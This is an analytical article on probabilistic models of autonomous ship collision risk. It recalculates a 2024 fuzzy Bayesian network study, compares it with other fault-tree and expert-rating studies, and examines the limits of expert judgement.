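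Blomaard, Nane and Hanea (2025), in *Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization*, put numbers on the trade-off. They also tested InterBeta, in which experts fill in only the best and worst rows of the table and the method interpolates the rest, with weights for the causes if the experts can supply them. The largest table in the comparison came from a polar bear network and has 72 rows of four probabilities, 288 in all:

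| Method | Numbers needed from experts | Rows with the same most likely state | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterBeta, best and worst rows only | 8 | 70.8% | 0.23 |
| InterBeta, plus a weight for each cause | 11 | 76.4% | 0.13 |
| Ranked nodes | 16 | 56.9% | 0.35 |
| Functional interpolation | 32 | 62.5% | 0.25 |
| InterBeta, plus a weight for each row | 78 | 81.9% | 0.03 |

The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Asking for more rows did not always reduce it. Adding a middle row to the simplest version of InterBeta raised its error from 0.23 to 1.03.

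A real panel would probably score worse than this, because the researchers tuned the InterBeta weights to fit the table they were trying to rebuild. But the table they treated as correct was itself a set of expert judgements. Blomaard and colleagues point out that experts get tired when they fill in a whole table, so a table built from 11 careful answers could be closer to reality than one built from 288.

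## What did the 2024 fault tree and fuzzy Bayesian network model find?

Li and colleagues used the priors and link probabilities to calculate forwards from the 27 basic events, and obtained a collision probability of 1.92% for a remotely controlled ship with nobody aboard. They then assumed that a collision had happened and calculated backwards to see which causes had become more likely.

### Which causes came out on top?

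The respondents rated heavy traffic as the most likely of the 27 factors, which gives it the highest prior, 0.0083. The next highest are 0.0072 for the ship's weak judgement of its situation and 0.0070 for low visibility. Li and colleagues attribute the traffic result to the mix of ships in a busy channel, where an autonomous ship has to keep changing its route and exchanging information with crewed vessels.

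To rank the causes after a collision, they used a sensitivity index:

index = (posterior − prior) / prior

A factor whose probability rises from 0.002 to 0.020 once a collision has happened scores 9. The four factors the researchers single out on this basis are external physical attack (by pirates or terrorists), poor training of shore operators, neglected maintenance and radar failure. None of them had an especially high prior probability, and attack, at 0.0025, was the sixth least likely of the 27. In their abstract, Li and colleagues put cyber-security threats fourth instead of radar failure.

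The team also ranked the events higher up the tree by sensitivity. Of the four main groups, collision risk was most sensitive to the environment, ahead of human error, ship and equipment failures, and attacks. One level down, it was most sensitive to shore-operator errors and management problems.

Li and colleagues give a reason for each of these results. A ship without a crew is harder to defend against boarders. Shore operators may lack the skill to handle an emergency, or even a qualification to command a ship. Equipment does the watching that an officer would otherwise do, so a radar failure matters more than it would on a crewed ship. Salt water, wind and waves wear the equipment down if nobody maintains it. Storms can delay signals from the shore.

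### Recommendations and stated limits

Earlier studies of crewed ships found human error to be the most important factor. For autonomous ships, Li and colleagues advise shipping companies to concentrate on preventing attacks, training shore operators for emergencies, inspecting radar and other equipment regularly, and protecting the control centre against hackers. They advise shipbuilders to improve sensing systems and reduce design and coding errors. Regulators could use the results to revise the collision rules, and insurers could use such an assessment to set premiums.

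Only 34 people answered the survey, which the 2024 paper attributes to how few autonomous ships are in service. It notes that other risk studies of these ships also relied on small panels. It calls for more experts and for experimental data, especially on human behaviour. To address a limit of the method, it also suggests a dynamic Bayesian network, which would track how the probabilities change as a situation develops.

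### Is 1.9% per year, per voyage or per encounter?

An insurer who wanted to set a premium from the 0.0192 would need to know its unit, and the paper gives none. The next table shows what the figure would mean for one ship that makes 50 voyages and meets 1,000 other vessels a year, both invented numbers:

| Unit of the 0.0192 | Collisions per ship |
|---|---|
| Per year | One in about 52 years |
| Per voyage | About one a year |
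| Per encounter | About 19 a year |

Of the three readings, a shipowner would find only the yearly one believable, though it would still mean a 38% chance of at least one collision over a 25-year working life. It also fits the survey's scale, which lists failures per year. But the calculation doesn't use the scale's yearly rates, so the yearly reading is a guess about what the researchers intended.

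Other studies that use the method are clearer about the period their probabilities cover, though not completely. In *A Fuzzy Bayesian Network approach for Risk Analysis in Process Industries*, which Li and colleagues cite, Yazdi and Kabir analysed a fire at an ethylene pipeline. For nine of the 25 basic events, they used failure rates from a database to calculate the probability of a failure within a year of 8,760 hours. For the other 16, they converted expert ratings into probabilities with the same formula as the 2024 model, so those probabilities don't refer to any set period. Their tree combines the two kinds.

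### From 10.5% to 1.9%

The rest of this section recalculates the model from its published numbers. These are not results that Li and colleagues report.

With strict OR gates throughout, the probability of a collision would be

1 − (1 − 0.0036) × (1 − 0.0033) × … × (1 − 0.0035) = 0.105

with one bracket for each of the 27 priors. The priors simply add up to 0.111, and the result is slightly lower because a ship with two of the factors still counts only once.

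The noisy-OR links reduce this figure. Li and colleagues report only two of the 42 link probabilities, both close to 0.57. If all 42 are 0.57, a factor that acts through three links, as most do, causes a collision with probability 0.57³ = 0.185, and 0.111 × 0.185 is about 0.02. The full calculation gives 0.022, because a few factors have a shorter route to a collision or more than one route.

Two of the 42 links are weak evidence that 0.57 is typical, but three more can be calculated from another published table. To test the model, the researchers raised the priors of low visibility, bad weather and swell in steps of five percentage points and recorded the probability of the event above them, "harsh natural environment". Each step for low visibility raises that probability by about 2.73 points, so the link is about 2.73/5, or 0.55. The same method gives 0.53 for bad weather and 0.56 for swell.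 All five known links lie between 0.53 and 0.58. Setting every link to 0.54 reproduces the published 0.0192.

Once the links are this similar, the total depends mainly on how many factors the tree contains and how many levels lie above them. The paper describes bad weather as storms, short gales, heavy rain and severe convective weather. If the researchers had listed these as four factors, each with the rating that respondents gave bad weather, the collision probability would have risen by about a sixth. Adding a level just below the collision, such as "dangerous situation", would have cut it by more than 40%. Neither change would affect a ship's actual safety. In a strict OR tree, the extra level would not change the result, because it would pass on its input unchanged.

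The choice of gates has a much larger effect. Yazdi and Kabir's expert ratings gave probabilities between 0.0016 and 0.0025, close to the lower priors of the 2024 model. But the fire in their model has a probability of 0.0000000036, about five million times lower than 0.0192, because several failures have to coincide before the gas ignites, while the 2024 tree requires no such combination.

### What does the sensitivity index measure?

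By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a factor is

P(factor | collision) = P(collision | factor) × P(factor) / P(collision)

Dividing by the prior, P(factor), and subtracting 1 gives the sensitivity index in another form:

index = P(collision | factor) / P(collision) − 1

A factor's prior, which is meant to express how often the factor occurs, cancels out and doesn't affect that factor's place in the ranking. P(collision) is the same for every factor, so the ranking depends only on how likely a collision is when each factor is present. The prior does slightly affect the other factors, because it contributes to the background risk they share.

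With all links at 0.57, the collision probability would rise from 2.2% to 3.6% if the respondents had judged heavy traffic ten times as likely, with a prior of 0.083. Physical attack would still score 8.8, against 4.6 for heavy traffic.

Reliability engineers have long used this ratio, P(top event | basic event) / P(top event). Haugen and Rausand call it the "risk achievement worth" in *Importance of Basic Events*, lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. The index is the risk achievement worth minus 1. According to the slides, the risk achievement worth indicates how important it is to keep an event as rare as it now is. A high score for physical attack is therefore a reason to keep attacks rare, but it does not show that attacks cause many collisions.

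With equal links, heavy traffic is present in 7.5% of the model's collisions and physical attack in 3.8%. Given these posterior probabilities, an investigator who knew only that a ship had collided should look for heavy traffic first, although attack has the higher index. This agrees with the paper's remark that priors and posteriors follow basically the same pattern, except for radar failure.

The slides describe a measure better suited to a company deciding what to fix, called the improvement potential. This is how much the probability of the top event would fall if the basic event could never happen, and it depends on both the event's place in the tree and its probability. Haugen and Rausand write that an event's importance should intuitively depend on both. Yazdi and Kabir included this measure in their ranking under the name "risk reduction worth".

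### Counting the routes to a collision

If a factor's own rating does not determine its rank, its links to the collision must. The four factors that Li and colleagues single out differ from the other 23 in their position in the tree. Physical attack feeds directly into one of the main groups, so it is only two links from the collision. Poor training, neglected maintenance and radar failure each have two routes to the collision, both three links long.

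The table below gives every link the value 0.57, so that any difference in the index comes from the shape of the tree:

| Factor | Prior | Routes to the collision | Probability that it alone causes one | Index | Fall in collision probability without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor training | 0.0032 | Two, of three links | 0.34 | 15 | 4.7% |
| Physical attack | 0.0025 | One, of two links | 0.32 | 14 | 3.6% |
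| Neglected maintenance | 0.0047 | Two, of three links | 0.31 | 14 | 6.4% |
| Radar failure | 0.0038 | Two, of three links | 0.31 | 14 | 5.2% |
| Heavy traffic | 0.0083 | One, of three links | 0.19 | 8 | 6.8% |
| Overloading | 0.0019 | One, of three links | 0.19 | 8 | 1.5% |

The fourth column follows from the noisy-OR rule. For physical attack it is 0.57² = 0.32. The two routes from poor training meet only at the collision, one through human error and the other through management problems, which gives 1 − (1 − 0.185)² = 0.34. The routes from maintenance and radar failure meet one step earlier, at the equipment group, and share the last link:

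[1 − (1 − 0.57²)²] × 0.57 = 0.31

The other 21 factors, which the table omits, also have one route of three links and an index of about 8. The four leading factors would therefore stand out even if the experts had considered every link equally strong. Heavy traffic ranks first and neglected maintenance second in relative improvement potential (last column), while physical attack drops to the middle of the 27 factors.

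With strict OR gates, all 27 factors would have the same index, 1/0.105 − 1 = 8.5, because the occurrence of any one of them would make a collision certain. The factors rank differently only when each level of the tree reduces the risk that passes through it.

The position of physical attack depends on a small choice in how the fault tree was drawn. The paper's list of risk factors puts piracy and terrorism under the heading "physical attack", beside "cyber-attacks". The fault tree keeps the cyber-attacks heading, which covers three factors, but drops the physical attack heading, which would cover only one. This is a sensible way to simplify a strict tree, but it removes a link. If the heading were restored with a link of 0.57, like the rest, the index for physical attack would fall from 14 to about 8.

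The rankings higher in the tree are less clear. Each main group has a single link to the collision, so its index depends almost entirely on that link, and with equal links all four groups score about 25. If Li and colleagues used the same index for the groups, the environment came first because the respondents gave it the strongest link, not because of the tree's shape. That link reflects how dangerous they judged a poor environment to be once present. With equal links, eliminating equipment failures would reduce the collision probability by about 43% and eliminating environmental causes by about 29%, partly because the equipment group has ten basic events and the environment group has six.

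With equal links, management problems rank first among the eight intermediate events below the groups, followed by equipment failure and then errors by shore operators. Li and colleagues rank management problems and operator errors highest. These two share a cause, poor training, so finding one makes the other more likely and raises the score of both.

A similar model of a port may show the same effect. In *Use of Fuzzy Fault Tree Analysis and Noisy-OR Gate Bayesian Network*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues combined ratings from three experts with noisy-OR tables to estimate the risk of accidents in five areas of Qinzhou Port in China. The estimates ranged from 0.054 to 0.089, but when the researchers assumed an accident and reasoned backwards, the same four chains of causes ranked highest in all five areas. They link this result to the noisy-OR tables, which were the same for every area. A separate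 sensitivity test, which varied the inputs, gave each area a different list of its ten most influential factors.

### What would refute this explanation?

Explaining the ranking by the layout of the tree assumes that the links are roughly equal, but 37 of the 42 are unpublished, and none of the five known links lies on a route from one of the four leading factors. An ordinary factor would match physical attack if its three links averaged 0.69, or if the two links from physical attack averaged 0.43. If the links on these routes differ by that much, the ranking would owe more to the experts' views of each danger than to the layout. Anyone with the full list could settle this in minutes by running the network with the real links and then with equal ones.

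The equal-link calculation also fails to explain part of the published discussion. After the four leading factors, Li and colleagues discuss false information, remote hijacking and hacking, and later mention design and coding errors. The calculation ranks all of these equally with overloading. If the researchers chose them by their index, differences between the links must have raised them above the rest.

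### Does the layout of the tree contain knowledge?

A defender of the model could accept this arithmetic and still find the ranking informative. Deciding that poor training can lead to a collision in two ways is a causal judgement, and a factor that does harm in two ways deserves more attention than one that does harm in only one. On this view, the experts contributed their knowledge when they helped to draw the tree, and the network calculated the consequences. When discussing the rise in the probabilities of poor training and neglected maintenance, the researchers mention that each has two parents.

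Reliability theory gives this reply some support. In *Importance measures for the dynamic flowgraph methodology*, a survey for the Finnish research centre VTT, Karanta describes "structural" measures that rank components from a system's layout alone. Their main benefit is that they need no failure probabilities, which makes them attractive for a new kind of ship. But Karanta also considers measures that assume equal failure probabilities uninformative for decisions. And the best-known structural measure, devised by the mathematician Zygmunt Birnbaum, would not produce the 2024 ranking. It counts the combinations of other failures in which a given component determines whether the system fails. In a tree made only of OR gates, a factor determines the outcome only if no other factor is present, so all 27 would tie.

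The strength of the reply depends on whether a factor's two routes are separate mechanisms or the same one under two labels. Poor training causes collisions when a badly trained operator makes a mistake, which the first route, through shore operator errors, already covers. The second route runs through management problems, presumably because training is the company's responsibility, but the collision would still result from the operator's mistake. Similarly, neglected maintenance causes collisions when equipment fails, and its route through management seems to describe the same event from the company's side. In both cases the network may count one chance of a collision twice.

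Li and colleagues have a better reason for giving radar failure two routes. They place it under the ship's structure and performance as well as under equipment failure because an autonomous ship depends so heavily on its sensing devices. But the same argument applies to the failure of other sensors, which they place only under equipment failure. If they had given sensor failure the second route too, its index in the equal-link calculation would have risen from 8 to about 14, making it one of the leading factors without any expert changing a rating.

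## Do other models of autonomous ship collisions agree?

In the 2024 model, a cause's rank depends partly on where Li and colleagues placed it in their tree. Other researchers have studied different ships, structured their models differently and taken their numbers from other sources, so we can be more confident that a cause is important if it also ranks high in their models. Seven studies since 2020 allow a comparison. Some calculate the probability that a ship fails to avoid another, and others only score hazards from expert ratings.

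### The ships and the methods

In *Risk assessment of collisions of an autonomous passenger ferry*, Guo, Haugen and Utne (2023) studied a ferry on a canal in Trondheim, Norway. The ferry would carry 12 people, according to the Norwegian University of Science and Technology's project page, *Risk analysis of the autonomous passenger ferry in Trondheim* (2019). Guo and colleagues identified the barriers that should prevent a collision with a crewed vessel, worked out how each could fail, and combined the failures in a Bayesian network.

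Lee, Theotokatos and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-informed collision avoidance system design for maritime autonomous surface ships*, drew a fault tree for the system that lets a 75-metre coastal cargo ship avoid other ships without human help. The tree's basic events are failures of single components, such as a camera or a navigation light, at rates taken mostly from manufacturers. The calculated probability that the system fails within 730 hours (one month) without maintenance ranges from 0.114 by day in good weather to 0.318 by day in bad weather.

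*Quantitative Risk Analysis of Collisions of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Yuzui and Itoh, 2024) models a ship with its crew on the bridge. The ship steers itself only within its operational design domain, the range of conditions the system was built for. Outside that range the crew take over, and Yuzui and Itoh assume that the takeover always succeeds. They also assume that the ship is within its range only 20% of the time, because the technology is still young. The ship's probability of failing to avoid a collision is 0.0266 per 24 hours.

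Liu and Che (2026), in *Collision Risk Analysis of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships Considering Mental Workload*, modelled a single encounter in which a remotely controlled ship has to give way to a crossing vessel. Each shore operator watches six ships. Liu and Che added up the demands on the operator's sight, hearing, thinking, hands and speech. The total was 20.6 for routine monitoring, 27.2 for checking the manoeuvre that the ship proposes and 41.6 for taking control. They assume that operators make more mistakes or drop tasks when the total exceeds 25. Including this effect raises the probability that the ship fails to avoid the other vessel from 0.0106 to 0.0498.

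Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied only human error in *Human errors analysis for remotely controlled ships during collision avoidance*. They took nine collision avoidance tasks from Chinese accident reports and asked experts how each could go wrong on a remotely controlled ship with a crew aboard. Their model uses belief rules, as does Chang and colleagues' model of autonomous ships in general.

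Two works from Istanbul Technical University are also based on belief rules, the 2025 paper *A multi-method approach to navigational risk assessment for maritime autonomous surface ships* and the 2026 doctoral thesis *A holistic approach to risk assessment for maritime autonomous ship operations*. The thesis uses seven experts' ratings to score 16 hazards, and the paper gives more weight to experts considered more reliable.

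| Study | Ship and situation | Method and source of numbers | Result | Ranked highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Autonomous ships, all operations | Belief rules; nine experts | Scores without a unit, from 28.8 to 62.6 | Crewed ships and object detection; cyber-attacks; design and coding errors |
| Guo and colleagues | Canal ferry and crewed vessels | Bayesian network; collected data and some expert estimates | Collision frequency | Remote supervisor fails to intervene |
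| Lee and colleagues | Coastal cargo ship without human help | Fault tree; mostly manufacturers' data | 0.114 to 0.318 per 730 hours (system failure) | Signals to other ships; sensing |
| Yuzui and Itoh | Ship with crew on the bridge | Bayesian network; published failure rates | 0.0266 per 24 hours (failure to avoid) | Sensing hardware |
| Zhou and colleagues | Remotely controlled, crew aboard | Belief rules; experts | Risk ratings of human errors | Poor coordination of people and computers in decisions |
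| Liu and Che | Remotely controlled, no crew, one crossing encounter | Extended fault tree; human-error data, earlier models, assumptions | 0.0106 per encounter, or 0.0498 with workload | Propulsion, steering and loss of control; data collection under high workload |
| Istanbul thesis | Open-sea and coastal voyages | Belief rules; seven experts | Scores from 0 to 125, highest about 45 | Sensor malfunctions; over-reliance on automation; cyber-attacks |

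### Converting a day into a month

Going by the table, Yuzui and Itoh's ship is about twelve times safer than Lee and colleagues' ship at its worst (0.0266 against 0.318). But the first figure covers a day and the second a month. Yuzui and Itoh assume that components fail at a constant rate λ, so the probability of at least one failure in t hours is

P(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

Their daily figure implies a rate of

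λ = −ln(1 − 0.0266)/24 ≈ 0.00112 per hour

Over 730 hours this gives 1 − e^(−0.82) ≈ 0.56, which matches the 0.559 that they report for a month. Their ship is therefore about 1.8 times as likely to fail in a month as the cargo ship at its worst. (Multiplying 0.0266 by the 30.4 days in 730 hours would give 0.81, which is too high because it counts some months twice.)

Neither figure is the probability of a collision. At 0.00112 per hour, the system would fail about once every 37 days, and Lee and colleagues point out that a failure may not cause a collision. Yuzui and Itoh describe the usual way to calculate a collision frequency, which is to work out from traffic data how many collisions would happen if no ship took evasive action, then multiply that number by the probability that the ships fail to avoid a collision. Guo and colleagues did this for the ferry, and theirs is the only collision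 frequency among the seven results.

To do the same for Yuzui and Itoh's ship, an analyst would also need to know how long a fault lasts. Suppose the ship meets another ship on a collision course 20 times a year, and the other ship gets out of the way in 95% of cases. If the crew repair each fault in two hours, the system is out of action about 0.2% of the time, and the ship collides about once in 450 years. If a fault lasts 24 hours, it collides about once in 38 years. These encounter and repair figures are invented, but the published models do not include real ones. Lee and colleagues assume that nobody repairs anything during the month, and Yuzui and Itoh's formula has no term for repairs.

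Mixed units also make it harder to check one model against another. Yuzui and Itoh regard their model as appropriate because its result, 0.559, is of the same order as those of two earlier fault trees, which gave 0.412 and, in Lee and colleagues' study, 0.114 to 0.318. Being of the same order is weak evidence for probabilities over a whole month, because they cannot exceed 1 however unreliable the system is. The hourly rates implied by 0.114 and 0.559 differ by a factor of nearly seven. Lee and colleagues compare their result with Goerlandt and Kujala's estimate of 0.26 collisions a year, or 2.17% a month, for conventional ships. But that estimate comes from a simulation of traffic in the Gulf of Finland, so it counts collisions among many ships.

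### A monthly probability in a single encounter

Liu and Che's result is per encounter, and it applies only if the other ship is on a collision course and also fails to avoid the collision. Some of their inputs, however, appear to be monthly. They take the probability that the software proposes no manoeuvre, 0.07039, from an earlier fault tree by Lee's group. A component that fails once in 10,000 hours has almost exactly this probability of failing within 730 hours:

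1 − e^(−730/10,000) ≈ 0.0704

For an hour-long encounter, the same rate gives 0.0001. The higher figure would suit a fault that nobody notices or repairs for a month, but an operator would notice if a ship stopped proposing manoeuvres.

Liu and Che's result is a weighted average. The ship fails to avoid the other vessel with probability 0.0419 if it proposes a manoeuvre and 0.1543 if it does not:

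0.9296 × 0.0419 + 0.0704 × 0.1543 = 0.0498

Replacing 0.0704 with 0.0001 gives 0.0419. The true effect is probably larger, because the same fault tree supplied other inputs, including the probability that the software proposes a wrong manoeuvre.

Their two figures for communication failure also look inconsistent. The earlier fault tree gives a probability of 0.11 that the communication system is unavailable, while the ferry study gives a probability of 0.00003 that the ship goes out of control, mainly because its link to shore is interrupted. The first event also covers contact with other ships and traffic services, but it is hard to see why that would make it about 3,700 times as likely.

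### Do they agree about sensors?

Sensing ranks at or near the top in the studies by Chang, Lee, Yuzui and their co-authors and in the Istanbul thesis, and radar failure is among the leading causes in the 2024 model. But "sensing" has different meanings across these studies.

In Yuzui and Itoh's model, about 96% of the failure probability comes from loss of situation awareness. The ship has 16 devices for this, from radar to a wave height meter, and the researchers assume that it needs all of them. Planning depends on one computer, so loss of situation awareness would still be the largest contributor even if every device were as reliable as that computer. A broken anemometer counts as a failure to avoid a collision even when the crew are steering by hand with a view from the bridge. The judgement of whether conditions are within the design range, which earlier models lacked, accounts for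 about 2%.

Adding a second Doppler sonar, which measures speed, would cut the total by 35%, more than adding a second unit of any other device. A second radar would cut it by 18%. In Lee and colleagues' tree, radar ranks near the bottom. It and the automatic identification system, through which ships broadcast their positions, back each other up, so both have to fail. The two studies also use very different failure rates. Radar runs for an average of 87,600 hours between failures in Lee and colleagues' study and about 4,900 in Yuzui and Itoh's. Lee and colleagues' most critical sensor is the echo sounder, which measures depth and has no backup, but it seems more relevant to groundings than to collisions.

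Chang and colleagues' top hazards concern recognition: failure to detect half-submerged drifting objects (62.6), wrong responses to ships that are towing, trawling or unable to manoeuvre freely (55.7), and poor interaction with crewed ships in heavy traffic (54.9). Sensor breakdown ranks 11th of 16, at 40.9. A company following Yuzui and Itoh would buy a second sonar, while one following Chang and colleagues would spend the money on recognition software.

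### Operators, software and communication

Shore operators rank high in most of the models that include them. According to Liu and Che, the ferry's result is most sensitive to a remote supervisor failing to intervene. Their own model makes a failure 4.7 times as likely once workload is included, although they assumed the numbers that determine this effect. Changing only the order in which an overloaded operator drops tasks lowers the probability from 0.0498 to 0.0287. Zhou and colleagues found poor coordination between people and computers to be pivotal, but they considered only human errors, so they could not compare it with sensor or engine failures.

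Human error also ranks third of six hazard groups in Chang and colleagues' study, but all three hazards in that group are mistakes by designers and programmers. The researchers dropped an operator's unfamiliarity with how the ship may react because it scored exactly 3.0 in a first survey, and they kept only hazards that scored more than 3. Lee and colleagues model a ship with no operator, and in Yuzui and Itoh's model the crew never fail to take over.

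Software ranks low as a cause of failure when researchers give it a failure rate, as they would for a pump. In Lee and colleagues' fault tree, decision-making causes 0.2% of failures by day in bad weather, because the ship carries two copies of the software and both must fail before decision-making does. The tree treats the copies as independent, although two copies of one program would make the same mistake. If the copies always failed together, the failure probability of the improved design, which duplicates signals and cheaper sensors, would rise from 0.028 to about 0.045. Lee and colleagues call the software's failure rate their most uncertain input. Better data may be hard to get because, as Gomola and Utne note, engineers can inspect the inner workings of neural networks only to a limited extent.

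Communication failure again means different things in different models. In Lee and colleagues' fault tree, the leading source of failure is the system that signals the ship's intentions to others, which causes 78% of failures by day in bad weather. This system includes ten navigation lights, and one dead light counts as a failure of the whole system. Chang and colleagues use the term for losing the link to shore, which has the lowest score of their 16 hazards.

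### Where the rankings conflict

Physical attack leads the 2024 ranking but is not among the 25 hazards that Chang and colleagues began with or the 16 in the Istanbul thesis. The experts in those two studies may well have thought attacks unimportant, but they were not asked about them.

Cyber-attacks rank second among Chang and colleagues' groups and third among the hazards in the thesis. This is probably partly because both studies also rate severity and difficulty of detection, so a hidden intrusion can score high even if it is rare. The 2024 model has neither rating, so being hard to detect does not raise a cyber-attack's rank there.

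The models disagree about weather, but much of the conflict comes from how they group the risks. Li and colleagues' 2024 model ranks the environment first of four groups, while Chang and colleagues rank it fifth of six and the thesis ranks it last of four. But Li and colleagues' environment group includes heavy traffic and obstacles, which Chang and colleagues place in their top group, with crewed ships and object detection. Chang and colleagues also dropped low visibility after the first survey, where it scored 2.5. In Lee and colleagues' fault tree, bad weather raises the risk because two more sensors have to work and the ship has to show its navigation lights by day, but it doesn't make any component less reliable.

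The models also disagree about engines and steering. These cause 61% of the remaining failures in Lee and colleagues' improved design, and Liu and Che count them among the most critical events because a failure of either one can prevent an avoiding manoeuvre. Yuzui and Itoh left them out because they considered them comparatively unlikely to fail. Chang and colleagues dropped total loss of propulsion and total loss of the rudder, which both scored 3.0.

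No two panels answered the same questions, so it is difficult to say how much of the conflict comes from the choice of experts. But Chang and colleagues' two surveys show how much the questions can matter. The first asked for a single score per hazard, and the second asked about likelihood, severity and detection separately. Six of the nine experts in the second survey had also taken part in the first. Loss of the link to shore tied for third of 25 hazards in the first survey and came last of 16 in the second, while fire fell from first to ninth. A lost link is obvious at once, so scoring detection separately may explain its fall. The three additional experts may have contributed, but they are unlikely to account for a change this large.

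### How much is agreement worth?

Agreement between models is strong evidence only if they could have disagreed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that sensing is a leading cause of collisions, and that a model has an 80% chance of ranking it near the top if it is and a 30% chance if it is not. One model ranking it near the top raises the probability from 50% to 73%, and a second, independent model doing the same raises it to 88%. If the second model copied its causes and numbers from the first, it would have agreed anyway, and the probability stays at 73%.

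The published models lie between these extremes. Yuzui and Itoh calculated the failure rate of their cameras from five sources, three of which are earlier models of autonomous ship collisions. They then checked their result against two of those three. Liu and Che used numbers from the ferry study and from Lee's group. Zaili Yang of Liverpool John Moores University is an author of the 2024 model and of the studies by Chang and by Zhou.

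Expert panels can repeat the conclusions of earlier studies when their list of hazards comes from those studies. Chang and colleagues drew their list from the literature, including a 2015 study by Rødseth and Burmeister that had already named interaction with other ships and the detection of objects as unacceptable hazards. Those two hazards make up the group that Chang and colleagues' experts ranked first, and the paper cites the 2015 study as support for that result. The agreement is some evidence, since the experts could have ranked the group lower, but it is weaker than if they had named the hazards unprompted.

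The Istanbul paper reports the same top three hazards after the researchers moved over-reliance on automation into the human-related group. This is unsurprising because regrouping a hazard does not change the ratings used to calculate its own score.

The Istanbul thesis and Yuzui and Itoh's model probably have the least in common, because the thesis draws on expert ratings and the model on equipment failure rates. Both rank sensor breakdowns first, which is better evidence than two expert panels agreeing on similar lists. However, Yuzui and Itoh's result depends on the assumption that a ship cannot avoid a collision if any one of its 16 sensing devices fails, which weakens this evidence.

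## How reliable are the experts' estimates?

Expert panels supplied the numbers for the 2024 model and several other models of autonomous ship collisions. The models' results can be no more reliable than the panels' judgement of rare events on a kind of ship few people have worked with.

### Who answered the 2024 survey?

Li and colleagues used answers from 34 people, of whom 18 were captains or other mariners, ten researched maritime risk and six worked for shipping companies. Twenty-eight had more than ten years of service, and 30 held posts at intermediate level or above.

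These figures describe careers in shipping, not experience with autonomous ships. The researchers looked for people who had helped develop, operate or manage autonomous ships, but they accepted indirect involvement, and their published profile of the panel doesn't show who had worked on such a ship or for how long. Few autonomous ships are in service, so most respondents must have gained their ten or more years on or around crewed ones. A captain with 20 years at sea knows how fog shortens the time to react, but may never have seen navigation software misread a radar picture. This matters because 14 of the model's 27 factors apply only to autonomous ships.

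Li and colleagues defend the panel as broad, writing that it included engineers who develop autonomous ships as well as shipmasters, chief engineers and academics, from universities, shipping companies, research institutes and shipyards around the world. The profile of the panel has no separate category for these engineers, so it is unclear how many there were. Still, better experts would probably be hard to find, since nobody has long experience of these ships.

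### Overconfidence, anchoring and shared errors

Experts tend to be too sure of their answers. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, reviewed 49 studies in which 530 experts gave ranges for quantities that researchers could check. About three quarters of the experts gave ranges that matched the true values so poorly that a standard statistical test would reject them. Colson and Cooke earlier found that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 of these studies were statistically accurate. Training helps, especially practice questions with feedback. The 2024 survey can't be used to measure overconfidence, because respondents chose a phrase and the researchers decided how wide a range it stood for.

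A second bias is anchoring, in which people start from one figure and adjust too little. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017), a review of the evidence on expert judgement in safety, gives the example of someone who estimates the death rate for driving and then for riding a motorbike. The two estimates will probably be closer together than the true rates. Respondents who rate one ship hazard after another may do the same, which could help explain why the 27 priors are so similar. Asking for the lowest and highest plausible values before a best estimate reduces anchoring.

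Averaging the estimates of many experts does little to reduce an error they share. Suppose the true probability of a failure is 0.002. If two experts estimate 0.001 and 0.003, their average is exactly right. If they estimate 0.004 and 0.006, the average is 0.005, which is no closer to the true value than one of the two estimates picked at random would be on average. Experts who have read the same reports about hacked ships may all err in the same direction.

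Statisticians express this through the correlation ρ between the experts' errors. If every pair has the same correlation, n experts are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With n = 34 and ρ = 0.3, an invented value, the result is 34/10.9, or about three. Adding respondents would barely help, because even a thousand could not be worth more than 1/0.3, or 3.3. Nobody knows the correlation for the 2024 panel. There is some reassurance in research that Cooke and colleagues cite, which found that very few experts had strongly correlated errors from one question to the next.

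### Equal votes and hidden disagreement

Li and colleagues write that an expert's job title, years of service and education can affect accuracy, but they gave all 34 respondents the same weight. Equal weighting is defensible. Rae and Alexander find that past performance is the only way to identify good forecasters, so giving senior staff extra weight might reward rank instead of accuracy. They also cite a 1989 review of twenty years of research, which found that a simple average is often the best way to combine forecasts.

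Averaging also hides disagreement among the experts, who were widely split over failure to give way. If each vote is taken as the centre of its fuzzy number, the mean is 0.411 and the standard deviation is 0.25. The standard error is 0.25/√34 = 0.043, so another 34 people from the same pool could easily have produced a mean between 0.33 and 0.49. Of the other 26 factors, 17 have scores in that interval. The interval corresponds to probabilities from 0.0012 to 0.0048, but the model uses only 0.0025.

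Comparisons between factors may be more precise than this suggests, because the same people rated all of them. A respondent who rates everything high raises every score without changing the order of the factors. Checking this would require the individual answers, which the researchers offer to share on request.

Averaging the corners of fuzzy numbers also resembles averaging the ends of experts' ranges, which Cooke and colleagues call a severe mistake. If one expert gives a range of 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11, the average is 5 to 6, which neither expert believes. Averaging their probabilities instead would keep half the weight near 0 to 1 and half near 10 to 11, so a reader could see that they disagreed.

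### When does expertise count?

Rae and Alexander consider three ways in which an expert might forecast better than other people. The expert might have information that others lack, understand the mechanism that produces the outcome, or be good at forecasting in general. They argue that special information helps little with rare accidents, because there are too few past cases to learn from and experts rarely find out whether their estimates were right. Even insurance underwriters who judged death rates, a subject close to their daily work, did only slightly better than lay people. Some people may be better forecasters in general, but identifying them takes a long record of forecasts.

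Rae and Alexander conclude that expert judgement plausibly deserves special standing, but only on well-understood local causal mechanisms, such as how a fire spreads or how a structure carries a load. A radar engineer's estimate of how heavy rain affects detection would qualify, and so might a captain's view of how much sea room a tanker needs to turn. How often pirates will attack crewless ships is a different kind of question, because it depends on the choices of people who have not yet encountered one.

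Rae and Alexander are more critical of how the estimates are then combined. They found no evidence that fuzzy methods, Bayesian networks or other complicated ways of combining opinions give more accurate forecasts than simple averaging. They cite a 2016 review that identified more than 30 papers using Bayesian networks and expert opinion to estimate maritime accident risk. Most suggested that the method was more objective and reduced bias, but none provided evidence that it was more accurate. Rae and Alexander object in particular to definitive claims based on these methods, for example a ranking of risks for cargo ships.

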